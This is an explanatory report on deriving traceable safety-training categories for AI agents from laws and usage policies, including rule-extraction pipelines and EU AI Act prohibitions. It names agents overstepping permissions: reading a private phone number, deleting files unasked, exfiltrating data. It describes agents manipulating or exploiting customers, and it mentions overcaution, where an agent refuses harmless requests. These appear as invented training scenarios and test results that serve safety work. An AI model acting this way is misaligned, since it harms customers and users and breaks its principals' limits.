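# Turning regulations and usage policies into traceable training categories for AI agents

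## From a written rule to a training example

Developers teach large language models to avoid harm partly by example. They collect or generate sample tasks, mark which ways of handling each task are acceptable, and train the model on the result. To organize thousands of examples, they sort them into categories of harm, such as fraud or privacy violations. Many of these categories come from a statute, a government framework, or the rules a developer publishes for its own customers. Turning such a text into training categories means finding the sentences that set rules an AI system could break, describing each violation precisely enough for a labeler to recognize it, and producing examples of it. The categories are traceable if someone can trace any example back to the sentence it is based on and find every example based on a given sentence.

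### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study, adds that agents pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. The criteria for inclusion in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The index covers 30 products. Thirteen of them automate business workflows, and eight of those 13 work through connectors to customer databases.

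The language model itself only produces text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, breaks a tool call into five steps:

1. An application sends the model a request, along with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments (a customer number, say).
3. The application runs the code behind that tool.
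4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes its reply or makes another call, and the loop continues for as long as the task requires.

This matters for training data because a program can check the tool name and arguments written in a tool call, and because the email may already have been sent by the time the model writes its final reply. Staufer and colleagues draw the same contrast with chatbots, which often cause harm only when a person acts on their output.

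The unit of training data for an agent is therefore the trajectory, the full record of one run: instructions, reasoning where present, tool calls, tool results and replies. The scenario is the task, tools and environment that produce the trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, formally defines a trajectory as a sequence of steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each of which pairs an action with the observation that follows it. The trajectory is unsafe if at least one step is unsafe, so a run in which the agent copied out a customer list at step four is unsafe even if its last message is harmless.

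### How post-training uses the examples

After a model has learned language from a large body of text, developers use post-training to shape how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers or trajectories. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own, each receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

For years the lesson in safety training was mostly when to refuse. Research has since moved toward explained answers and safer alternatives, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Every safety-related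 prompt belongs to a category, and every category has a written specification of what counts as unsafe. For fine-tuning, OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt, records a model's reasoning and answer, discards unsafe answers, and then trains on the prompt without the specification. In reinforcement learning the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores compliance with the specification, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however useful it was. A safe but useless answer earns little too. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. That was a test on chat prompts.

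An agent can also stop and ask. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow a confirmation policy that lists moments when the agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before certain purchases or messages. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. When asked to "clear unnecessary files", most of the comparison models deleted files, while the model trained with the paper's method asked for confirmation.

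Loye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on agents with simulated tools. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks was 52.7% before training. It fell to 39.1% after fine-tuning on safe trajectories and to 15.9% after reinforcement learning with an itemized checklist. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at calling tools correctly. Its score on a standard test fell from 83.7 to 57.6, compared with 79.5 for the checklist method. The evidence against example trajectories is limited because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them, and better ones might have worked better. Still, the results suggest that a category should come with checks a program can run as well as examples to imitate.

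### What a leaf category does

Categories of harm usually form a hierarchy. "Privacy" might sit at the top, "misuse of personal data" below it, and "reading personal records without authorization" below that. Developers label individual training examples with the most specific categories, called leaf categories.

A leaf category influences which scenarios get written. For *AgentDoG*, the laboratory defined the categories first, then had language models write tasks to fit them. The category also supplies the trajectory's label, and developers often report results by category. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on adversarial workplace tasks without the confirmation policy and counted harmful outcomes. The overall rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. By category, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and data exfiltration, the leaking of data to places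 it should not go, fell from 14.1% to 4.3%. With the confirmation policy on, Astra's overall rate fell further, to 3.0%, but its exfiltration rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. The overall rate doesn't show that increase, which may well be noise.

A harm without a category tends to have no scenarios, no label and no row in the results.

### Four kinds of source text

Binding law carries the most force. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on the companies that provide AI models and systems and on those that use them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

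Codes of practice rank one step below legislation. The Act's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. If providers of the most capable models sign up, they must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The safety measures the code expects can include curating training data.

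Voluntary frameworks are guidance that an organization may adopt or ignore. The most important one for this work is the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a catalog of risks and suggested actions.

Usage policies are a developer's published rules on what its models may be used for, and contracts make them binding. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, for instance, customers agree not to use the services in ways that violate the law or OpenAI's policies. Some of these rules are very specific. OpenAI forbids using its models to prepare training data, grading rubrics or reinforcement-learning environments for models meant to compete with its own, which matters to anyone who plans to generate safety data with them. Anthropic explicitly applies its policy to agents. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists surveillance and unauthorized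 data collection among the forbidden uses, and the company intends to add examples as agents become more capable.

Legal force is a poor guide to how useful a text is for training. The AI Act's requirement to keep technical documentation is legally binding, but it is a provider duty, which only a company can meet or breach, so no trajectory could show an agent doing either. A usage policy's ban on collecting private data is binding only as a contract term, but an agent can breach it with a single tool call. The ban is a conduct rule, meaning a rule that an agent could breach, or help a user breach, by its own actions.

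### One rule from start to finish

Under an archived version of Anthropic's usage policy, users must not "misuse, collect, solicit, or gain access to private information without permission". Its examples of private information include non-public contact details. A developer could derive the leaf category "reading personal data without authorization" from this clause.

The developer first writes a definition sheet, which lists the criteria a labeler uses to decide whether a trajectory belongs in the category. The sheet might include any case where the agent retrieves personal data that the requester has no permission to see, and exclude cases where such data appears unrequested in a tool result.

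The next step is to write a scenario. An office agent at a furniture wholesaler has access to the customer database. The company's instructions let sales staff see business phone numbers, but only the billing team may see private ones. The database connector does not enforce this, so the agent could look up either kind. A salesperson asks the agent to arrange a call with a customer who has not answered for two weeks.

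| | Compliant trajectory | Violating trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Tool called | `get_customer_record` | `get_customer_record` |
| Arguments | customer 4417, `business_phone` | customer 4417, `private_phone` |
| What follows | The agent gives the business number and offers to send an email | The agent gives the salesperson the private number |
| Label | Safe | Unsafe: reading personal data without authorization |
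| Provenance tag | Anthropic usage policy, archived version, clause on private information | The same |

The two calls differ in one argument. The provenance tag names the source document, its version and the clause. The compliant trajectory needs a tag too, because it shows the agent where the boundary lies.

For fine-tuning, the developer would have the model imitate the compliant run. For reinforcement learning, the clause becomes a check: `private_phone` must not appear in the arguments. The weights from *RUBAS* show what such a check is worth. For legitimate tasks that touch sensitive data, Loye and colleagues weight tool choice at 2.5, arguments at 2.0, the final response at 1.5 and helpfulness at 2.5, and score each from −1 to 1. Imagine a run in which the agent looks up the private number, leaves it out of its reply and completes the task anyway. It fails only on arguments, so its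 reward is

$$\frac{2.5 - 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5}{8.5} \approx 0.53,$$

against 1 for a clean run. The breach still earns a positive score. What saves the lesson is that the training algorithm compares several runs of the same task, so this run loses to a clean one. If every run contained the same lookup and got the same score, the model would learn nothing from the comparison. And a reward that looks only at the prompt and the final reply, like the one Yuan and colleagues describe for chat, would miss the lookup entirely.

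The version in the tag matters because policies change. In the archived text, a neighboring clause on privacy rights covers sharing personal information without consent, accessing private data unlawfully, and "violating any relevant privacy regulations". ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party record of policy clauses, has a version dated November 12, 2026 that keeps the first two but not the third. A tag that read only "Anthropic usage policy, privacy" could refer to either version.

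With hundreds of clauses from several texts, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose the source texts and record their versions.
2. Split them into clauses, and separate conduct rules from provider duties.
3. Merge overlapping clauses into one hierarchy, as the AIR 2024 taxonomy did for government and company policies.
4. Write a definition sheet for each leaf category.
5. Build scenarios and trajectories that carry provenance tags.
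6. Check coverage with a coverage matrix, a table of clauses against scenario types that counts the examples in each cell.
7. Divide the training budget among the categories.
8. Choose between training on fixed categories and training a policy-conditioned model, which reads the applicable rules at the time of use.
9. Allow for differences between jurisdictions, and relabel or retire examples when a text changes. (To retire an example is to withdraw it from future training runs while keeping it in an archive.)

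### Who needs the link

An engineer needs traceability when a clause changes. The *AgentDoG* dataset has over 100,000 trajectories. If each trajectory is tagged with its source clauses, an engineer can find the ones affected by a revision with a database query. Without tags, someone has to reread the data or guess from the category names, and guessing is hard when a category merges clauses from three documents.

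An auditor works in the opposite direction, starting with a rule and looking for the categories, number of examples and test results that came from it. Tags make these possible to find, but they show only that the developer tried to teach the rule, not that the model learned it.

A harm may be missing from the data for several reasons. The source texts may not mention it. Someone may have filed the clause under provider duties, or merged it into a broader category where it got no examples of its own. Or the examples may have failed quality control, which is quite possible given that the filters for *AgentDoG* removed about 48% of the generated trajectories. Each cause needs a different fix, but a researcher can't tell which one applies from the data alone.

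### How little developers publish

Developers publish little about their internal category lists. Yuan and colleagues name only a few of OpenAI's categories, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing" and "Privacy". The Astra system card (the developer's own safety report) covers seven categories of harmful outcome but describes the training data only in general terms. Developers also disclose little about agent safety more broadly. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields across the 30 products in their index. Only four products had a system card written specifically for the agent, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

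Much of the evidence on how categories work in training therefore comes from academic datasets, whose creators publish their full category lists. This evidence is limited because the scenarios are largely synthetic and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In addition, the *AgentDoG* data was used to train guard models, which judge agents' trajectories after the fact, rather than the agents themselves.

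## Finding the clauses an agent can break

Laws and policies mix rules about conduct with rules about paperwork, staffing and product design. Once a developer has chosen the source texts, someone must read them clause by clause and pick out the rules an agent could break. A clause is the smallest numbered or separable piece of a text that states one rule.

### Three questions for each clause

1. Whom does the clause bind?
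2. Could an agent breach it, or help a user breach it, by its own actions?
3. Would the breach show in a trajectory?

The law binds people and organizations, never the agent itself. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act does not define "agent". The Act does define providers, who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system professionally (definitions reproduced in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, 2026).

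The agent in a scenario should work for an organization that the rule binds. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds organizations such as hospitals and insurers, so a hospital's agent could breach it by emailing a patient's file to a stranger. If a furniture wholesaler's agent emailed out a customer's medical note, that would also be wrong, but under a different rule.

For the question about actions, it helps to try writing a tool call that would break the rule. If nobody can think of one, the clause is probably a provider duty, a label that also covers duties on deployers that only a company can meet. An agent can also break a rule by helping a user do something prohibited. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) gives an example from GitLab, a code-hosting platform whose users must not "facilitate the distribution of illegal content". An agent that uploads such content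 at a user's request breaks this rule.

The question about trajectories is included because labelers see only the trajectory. If an agent could break a rule without leaving a trace there, the clause is still a conduct rule, but someone has to design a scenario that exposes the breach before labelers can label the examples reliably.

### Four clauses put to the test

| Clause | Whom it binds | Could an agent's action breach it? | Would it show? | Result |
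|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d): publish a summary of training content | Provider of a general-purpose model | No | No | Provider duty |
| GitLab policy: do not access, modify, delete or share confidential data without authorization | GitLab's users | Yes | Yes, if the record includes permissions | Conduct rule |
| HIPAA: do not use genetic data for underwriting | Health insurers | Yes | Yes, if the task states the purpose | Conduct rule |
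| GDPR, Article 22: limits on fully automated decisions about people | The organization making the decision | Yes | Only if the record shows what a person did | Borderline |

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what went into training. The company breaches this duty by not publishing, and an agent's tool call cannot breach it. An agent could draft a false summary, but that run fits better under a rule against deception, since otherwise every paperwork duty would become a conduct rule.

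A single delete command can breach the GitLab clause, but whether it does depends on permissions, so the scenario has to state them in the instructions or return them in a tool result. Whether a lookup breaches the HIPAA clause depends on its purpose. A doctor's agent and an underwriter's agent might look up the same genetic test with identical calls, and a labeler can tell which lookup is forbidden only from the task.

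Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers when it ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails. The tool call that sends a rejection looks the same whether a recruiter studied the ranking or never opened it. A developer can make violations detectable by adding an approval tool to the environment, so that the trajectory shows whether the agent waited for a human decision. Without that tool, the clause should stay out of the training set. A lawyer should check the article's exceptions before anyone writes labels.

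Provider duties still need to be handled, but they are more useful as requirements and guiding questions for companies than as training data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) puts Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act in this form. The developer should keep each rejected clause on file with the reason for rejecting it, because agents that get new tools may become able to break it.

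### How Policy-to-Tests extracts rules

Sorting assumes that someone has already found the clauses. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, describe a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests (P2T) that uses language models for much of this work. It has seven steps, counting repair separately:

1. Chunking. A program strips out boilerplate and splits the document into passages, each with an identifier. Paragraphs worked best. Single sentences lost the qualifiers around them, and overlapping windows produced duplicates.
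2. Clause mining. Fixed filters look for words such as "must" and "except", named actors, deadlines and cross-references. This optional step saves money but can miss duties that lack such words or run over several bullet points.
3. Structured extraction. A language model turns each passage into one or more rules with fixed fields.
4. Repair. Another model call looks for problems such as an empty scope or a requirement that contradicts its own exception, and a repair model makes the smallest edit that fixes them. Optional checks look for contradictions between rules and test whether small changes of wording flip a rule's meaning.
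5. De-duplication. The pipeline merges rules with the same fields, and then rules with similar meanings, while keeping the links to all their source passages.
6. Testability tagging. A model decides whether a rule has an objective pass or fail, and what evidence would settle it: inputs and outputs, logs, access records, a code repository and so on.
7. Example generation. For testable rules that inputs and outputs can settle, a model writes harmless prompts that should pass and adversarial ones meant to provoke a violation.

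To see what the fields hold, take a baggage rule from the airline policy that Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, used to generate training tasks for agents. Filled in by hand, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source: document, citation, passage identifier | Airline policy, baggage section, passage 12 |
| Scope: actor, data domain, context | Customer service agent; reservations; booking or changing a flight |
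| Hazard | The customer gets baggage without paying for it |
| Conditions | The bags exceed the free allowance for the customer's membership and cabin class |
| Exceptions | The customer pays $50 for each additional bag |
| Requirement | Do not add the bags |
| Evidence named in the text | None |
| Severity | Low |
| Testability: yes or no, reason, type of evidence | Yes; the booking call shows the number of bags and the payment; inputs and outputs, logs |

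The source field has no slot for the document's version, so anyone who uses this format for provenance tags has to add one.

### What P2T found in four documents

| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs | Coverage of human-marked passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.55 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 | 0.71 |
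| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 | 0.76 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 | 0.75 |

The fourth column adds up to 45, but Datla and colleagues report a total of 50, apparently because their totals include a fifth document that the table leaves out. The NIST text is the general AI Risk Management Framework, and the results don't cover the Generative AI Profile.

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, and providers do most of the work of meeting them, so the zero is not surprising. The sample did not include the Act's prohibited practices, which are a likelier source of conduct rules. HIPAA did much better because many of its rules concern who may see or share a record, and an assistant can break such a rule in a single reply.

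The input-output count is a rough guide to the number of conduct rules, but it is probably too low for agents, because some of the rules that P2T assigns to logs or access records would be visible in a trajectory. Under Article 10(5) of the AI Act, for example, a provider may use sensitive personal data to detect bias only after verifying that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. An agent that prepares datasets could load the sensitive records without checking, and the trajectory would include that call.

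The testability tag can mislead in the other direction. An inspector can easily test whether a company keeps its documentation, but keeping it is the provider's duty. P2T's tags therefore can't replace the three questions.

### What a missed clause costs

Human annotators also extracted rules from samples of each document. Coverage is the share of the passages they marked for which P2T produced at least one rule. On the AI Act, coverage was 0.55, so P2T produced nothing for about 9 of the 20 marked passages. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few passages (the 95% interval is 0.55 ± 0.20), but even at the top of that range, P2T would miss a quarter of them.

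A passage counts as covered even if the rule's content is wrong. When Datla and colleagues compared the individual fields with the human versions, similarity averaged 0.24 on the AI Act, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no more than 0.30 on any document. Different wording may explain some of the low scores, but the paper's description, "closely match", still seems too generous.

The repair step had mixed effects. With GPT-5-mini, it raised coverage from 0.93 to 0.94 and the match score for whom a rule binds from 0.54 to 0.66. With GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.80, although the paper's text reports an improvement for both models.

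Missing a clause is worse than extracting a false rule, which a reviewer can delete in a minute. A missed clause gets no training examples, and a coverage matrix built from the extracted rules won't show the gap because the clause has no row. The matrix therefore needs a row for every numbered clause in the original document, including those that produced no rule.

The human extractions are not a perfect standard either. Two annotators worked on each passage, and they agreed well on whether it contained a rule (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on whom the rule binds (0.63 on a similar scale). Because this is the first question in the sorting test, it is worth having a second person check the answer.

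Datla and colleagues also tested three of the HIPAA rules as filters on an assistant's replies. Across 60 prompts, violations fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a language model. This suggests that extracted rules can be good enough to enforce at the time of use, but the experiment did not test training.

### ShieldAgent's extraction format

ShieldAgent, the system built by Chen and colleagues, checks the actions of web agents against written policies. It starts with a shorter record than P2T's:

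- Definition: the terms a reader needs to interpret the rule.
- Scope: when and to whom the rule applies.
- Policy description: the restriction itself.
- Reference: where in the source document it comes from.

The instructions tell the model to copy the policy's exact words, to keep separate policies apart, and to write "None" when the definition or scope is unclear. Copying is a sensible precaution, since a paraphrase could drop a qualifier before anyone has checked it. In the next stage, a model turns the record into logic that a program can evaluate. For the GitLab clause on confidential data, the published result is roughly:

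$$\text{confidential} \land \neg\,\text{authorized} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{delete}$$

A reviewer should catch two errors in this example. The clause forbids four actions (accessing, modifying, deleting and disseminating), but the formula covers only deletion, so the other three need their own rules. The definition field also explains "confidential information" as unauthorized access, modification or dissemination of protected data, which describes the breach instead of the data, so a labeler still wouldn't know which files are confidential.

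When Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on agents' trajectories, it identified 90.1% of the violated rules. That result is for the whole system, including its later refinement of the rules, so it does not show how many clauses the extraction step missed.

The four-part record is a good first pass for training data because a lawyer can review it quickly. P2T's separate fields for conditions and exceptions become useful once someone has to write scenarios.

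### Reading by hand or with a model

Processing documents with models is cheap. P2T processed its documents for about $20 in total. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of US rulemaking, used GPT-5-mini to extract obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exceptions from about 40,000 rule documents for $67.60.

Extraction accuracy depends heavily on the text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) gave models the internal design documents of two company applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had listed for a human resources tool and 19% for a security operations tool. Abichandani and colleagues used policies written as instructions for agents. Their extraction found 92.1% of 63 hand-listed rules, and 94.6% of the rules it produced were correct. The two studies used different models and documents, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to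 the gap. But it is easier to extract rules from a short list of instructions than from a design document that mentions a restriction in passing.

Reading by hand is slower. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs 5 to 8 minutes per rule, so the 385 rules in the four documents above would take between 32 and 51 hours, not counting time to resolve disagreements. That is about a week of work, which is little time for a project that will generate tens of thousands of trajectories.

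With a handful of source texts, a person should read every clause, as the AIR 2024 taxonomy researchers did, and a model can then check for omissions. With thousands of documents, a model has to do the first reading. Reviewers should then sample both the passages it discarded and the rules it produced. If they read 100 randomly chosen discards and find no missed rule, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the discards contain one.

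### Typical errors and a check for each

Extraction errors are common enough to plan for. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), static checks repaired or rejected 37% of machine-extracted rules for an airline agent and 13% for a retail agent.

**Reversed polarity** means that the extracted rule permits what the text forbids, or the reverse. A milder version turns "may" into "must". In an example from *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), the text allows a company to close a complaint if the consumer consents, but the extracted rule required it to. The error came from an early prompt and did not recur. An agent trained on that rule would learn to close complaints that staff had good reason to keep open.

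Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, check extracted rules by back-translation. They use a template to turn each rule into a plain English sentence, then use a separate model call to judge whether the source sentence states that rule. To test the method, they swapped permissions and prohibitions in 120 rules, and the check caught all 120. The source texts were software requirements, such as those for a health-record system, which are more regular than legislation.

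An extracted rule has over-wide scope when it permits more than its source sentence does, such as opening the whole patient record when the sentence only lets someone see the patient's medical identifier. Back-translation caught 109 of 120 inserted errors of this kind, while checks of only whether the rules were well formed caught 11.

An extracted rule can also wrongly extend from one organization to another, which is harder to catch. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturer that hires an outside provider to run medical checks on its workers. An exception for occupational medicine allows the provider to process the health data. The extracted rule treated the whole program as one unit, so the exception also covered the manufacturer's HR department, which had no right to the data. The rule had passed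 a round of review by four verifier agents. The remedy is to write a separate rule for each organization and purpose, and to have a legal expert confirm who may rely on each exception.

Extracted rules can lose their exceptions, as the baggage rule above did. The pipeline of Abichandani and colleagues extracted the rule that bags must not exceed the free allowance, but left out the option to pay $50 for another bag. An agent trained on that rule would turn away customers willing to pay, and the labels would mark this as correct. *GUIDE* (2026), which extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents, found the same pattern. Its pipeline sent 28.6% of the rules to human reviewers, mostly because they captured the main case but missed conditions that apply in edge cases.

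Back-translation is weaker at catching a missing exception, because a rule without its exception still sounds like the original sentence. On the real output of their system, Habib and colleagues found 26 of 31 errors by having a person review 10.5% of the sentences. Three of the five errors they missed were lost conditions. A more direct check is to search the source passage, and any clause it refers to, for words such as "unless", "except" and "only if". If one appears but the rule lists no conditions or exceptions, a person should read the passage. Each exception should also get its own compliant scenario, such as one in which the customer pays and the agent adds the bag.

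Another way to find lost exceptions is to have several models formalize the same clause and look for cases where their versions give different answers. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) does this for ten legal provisions and identifies 148 representative edge cases, at least one of which came from a model's misreading. The method cannot find a mistake that all the models share. Habib and colleagues saw a hint of this when adding a judge from a different model family to their own check reduced the number of missed errors only from five to four.

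## Deriving categories from the EU AI Act

The AI Act's conduct rules are mostly in Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, and not in the requirements for high-risk systems that Policy-to-Tests analyzed. The lists of systemic risks in the code of practice for general-purpose models and of high-risk uses in Annex III also help, but in a more limited way.

### How the Act applies to agents

The Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that they fall under the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission considers the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and notes that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. It calls its views on agents preliminary, but the AI Office and national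 authorities already began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Several companies can have duties for the same agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have both the model and the agent to supervise, and each may have a different provider. The organization that uses the agent is a deployer with duties of its own. For the furniture wholesaler's office agent, the companies with duties could be the model developer, the software firm that sells the agent, and the wholesaler. The wholesaler probably doesn't train any models, so it has to give the agent its rules through instructions.

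Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents poorly because it rests on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear. Both assumptions are harder to maintain for an agent that adapts and acts on its own. They also argue that refusals and filters work much better against a single harmful request than against harm that builds up over many steps. A training set drawn from the Act should therefore include runs in which no single request looks harmful.

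Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. This checklist is the most useful idea in this literature for writing scenarios. If a scenario leaves out one of the three, a labeler will often be unable to tell which rule applies.

### The ten prohibited practices

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains Article 5 as amended in July 2026. Nine of its ten prohibitions cover marketing a system, putting it into service and using it. The provider, usually a company, markets the system and puts it into service, so those parts are provider duties. An agent's conduct matters because of the ban on use. If a lender's agent deceives borrowers, the lender is using an AI system that deceives people.

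| Point | Prohibited practice, in short | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation or deception that leads to significant harm | Carry it out in its own messages |
| (b) | Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation | Carry it out in its own messages |
| (ba) | Realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent | Carry it out with an image, video or audio tool |
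| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Carry it out with an image or video tool |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Carry it out with access to records, or help build it |
| (d) | Predicting crime by a person from profiling or personality alone | Carry it out with access to records, or help build it |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Carry it out with a browser or code, or help build it |
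| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Mostly help a user build or run it |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Mostly help a user build or run it |
| (h) | Live biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement | Neither, for most agents |

An agent can manipulate or exploit people without being asked to. The bans on both practices apply even when distorting someone's behavior is an effect rather than the objective, so an agent told to "increase renewals" could put its employer in breach. Agents usually score tenants or scrape faces because a user asked them to. The training set therefore needs scenarios in which the user requests the harmful practice and scenarios in which the agent adopts it while pursuing an ordinary goal.

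Points (f) and (g) are in the "mostly help" group because an agent can carry out these practices only if it can analyze faces, voices or similar data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, so an agent that summarizes the mood of staff emails probably falls outside point (f). Point (f) also has an exception for medical and safety uses. Point (h) bans only the use of live identification, and its exceptions depend on national law and prior authorization. Few agents will have access to a police camera network, and a developer whose agents lack that access can record point (h) as out of scope.

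If a coding agent writes a prohibited scoring product for a client, the client who sells or uses it is most directly in breach, but the agent's provider still has reason to train the agent not to do this. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects providers to anticipate prohibited uses and build in safeguards, even for general-purpose systems. The Act bans practices rather than technologies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so a general-purpose product is not automatically exempt.

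Developers should not copy the Act's exemption for personal use into their labels. The Act's duties on deployers do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who uses an image tool to turn a photo of a former partner into a nude may fall outside the ban on use, though not outside criminal law. The tool's provider must still guard against foreseeable misuse, including misuse by private users. The label should depend on what the agent did, whether or not the person asking was a professional.

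### Leaf categories for four of the prohibitions

The scenarios below are invented, and each describes a violation.

| Prohibition | Leaf category | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deceptive pressure to commit | A lender's agent invents a midnight deadline, and a customer takes out a loan she cannot repay. |
| Manipulation | Fabricated evidence | An agent that runs a patient forum posts made-up testimonials to move members off their medication and onto a supplement. |
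| Manipulation | Building a manipulative system | A coding agent writes a casino chatbot that gives losing players false odds to keep them betting. |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Exploiting age or disability | A sales agent reads in a customer's file that he has dementia and sells him the same service contract four times. |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Exploiting financial hardship | A debt-collection agent learns that a woman has lost her job and steers her into a ruinous refinancing deal. |
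| Social scoring | Scoring with data from an unrelated context | A housing agency's agent ranks applicants by several years of their social media posts and rejects the lowest. |
| Social scoring | Disproportionate treatment | A city library's agent scores readers on their conduct and bans one for ten years over three late returns. |
| Biometric categorization | Inferring a protected trait | A nightclub's agent runs guests' photos through an image tool and tags each guest's likely religion. |
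| Biometric categorization | Building a trait classifier | A coding agent trains a model for an advertiser that guesses sexual orientation from profile pictures. |

Each category has a legal boundary, and a compliant scenario should fall just inside it. Social scoring requires a score that leads to bad treatment, so the trajectory has to show that treatment, such as a rejection or a ban, or at least state what the score is for. The biometric prohibition lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not age. It also does not cover labeling and filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a compliant example could be an agent that sorts such a dataset to check whether a face-matching product works equally well for everyone.

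A developer may want a category that is wider than the law. *AgenticEval* (2025), a system that generates safety tests from regulations, rewrites the Act's manipulation ban as a plain rule for AI-generated content. Significant harm is one of the Act's conditions for a violation, but the rewritten rule puts it after the word "especially" and so also covers harmless manipulation. Training on this wider category is sensible, since few companies want an agent that lies to customers, even over small sums. But the provenance tag should record that the category goes beyond its clause. Otherwise an auditor will read the examples as a statement of what Article 5 prohibits.

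### Intimate images and child abuse material

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5. They have applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for violations at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

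Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The leaf category can stay at that level of detail, as in "generating or altering realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent." More graphic subcategories would teach the agent little and would require more graphic examples.

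The legal text and its preamble provide good examples of compliant cases. Editing an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulation if the edit exposes nothing more and leaves any sexual activity unchanged, so the ban does not apply to adjusting the contrast. It also does not apply to clothing try-on tools that leave intimate parts covered. An agent trained only on violations might refuse harmless requests, such as showing a customer how a coat would look on her.

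For intimate material of adults, the violation is visible in the call to the image tool, so a trajectory doesn't need a picture. The environment can contain a dummy tool that records the arguments and returns nothing. The people in the scenarios should be fictional.

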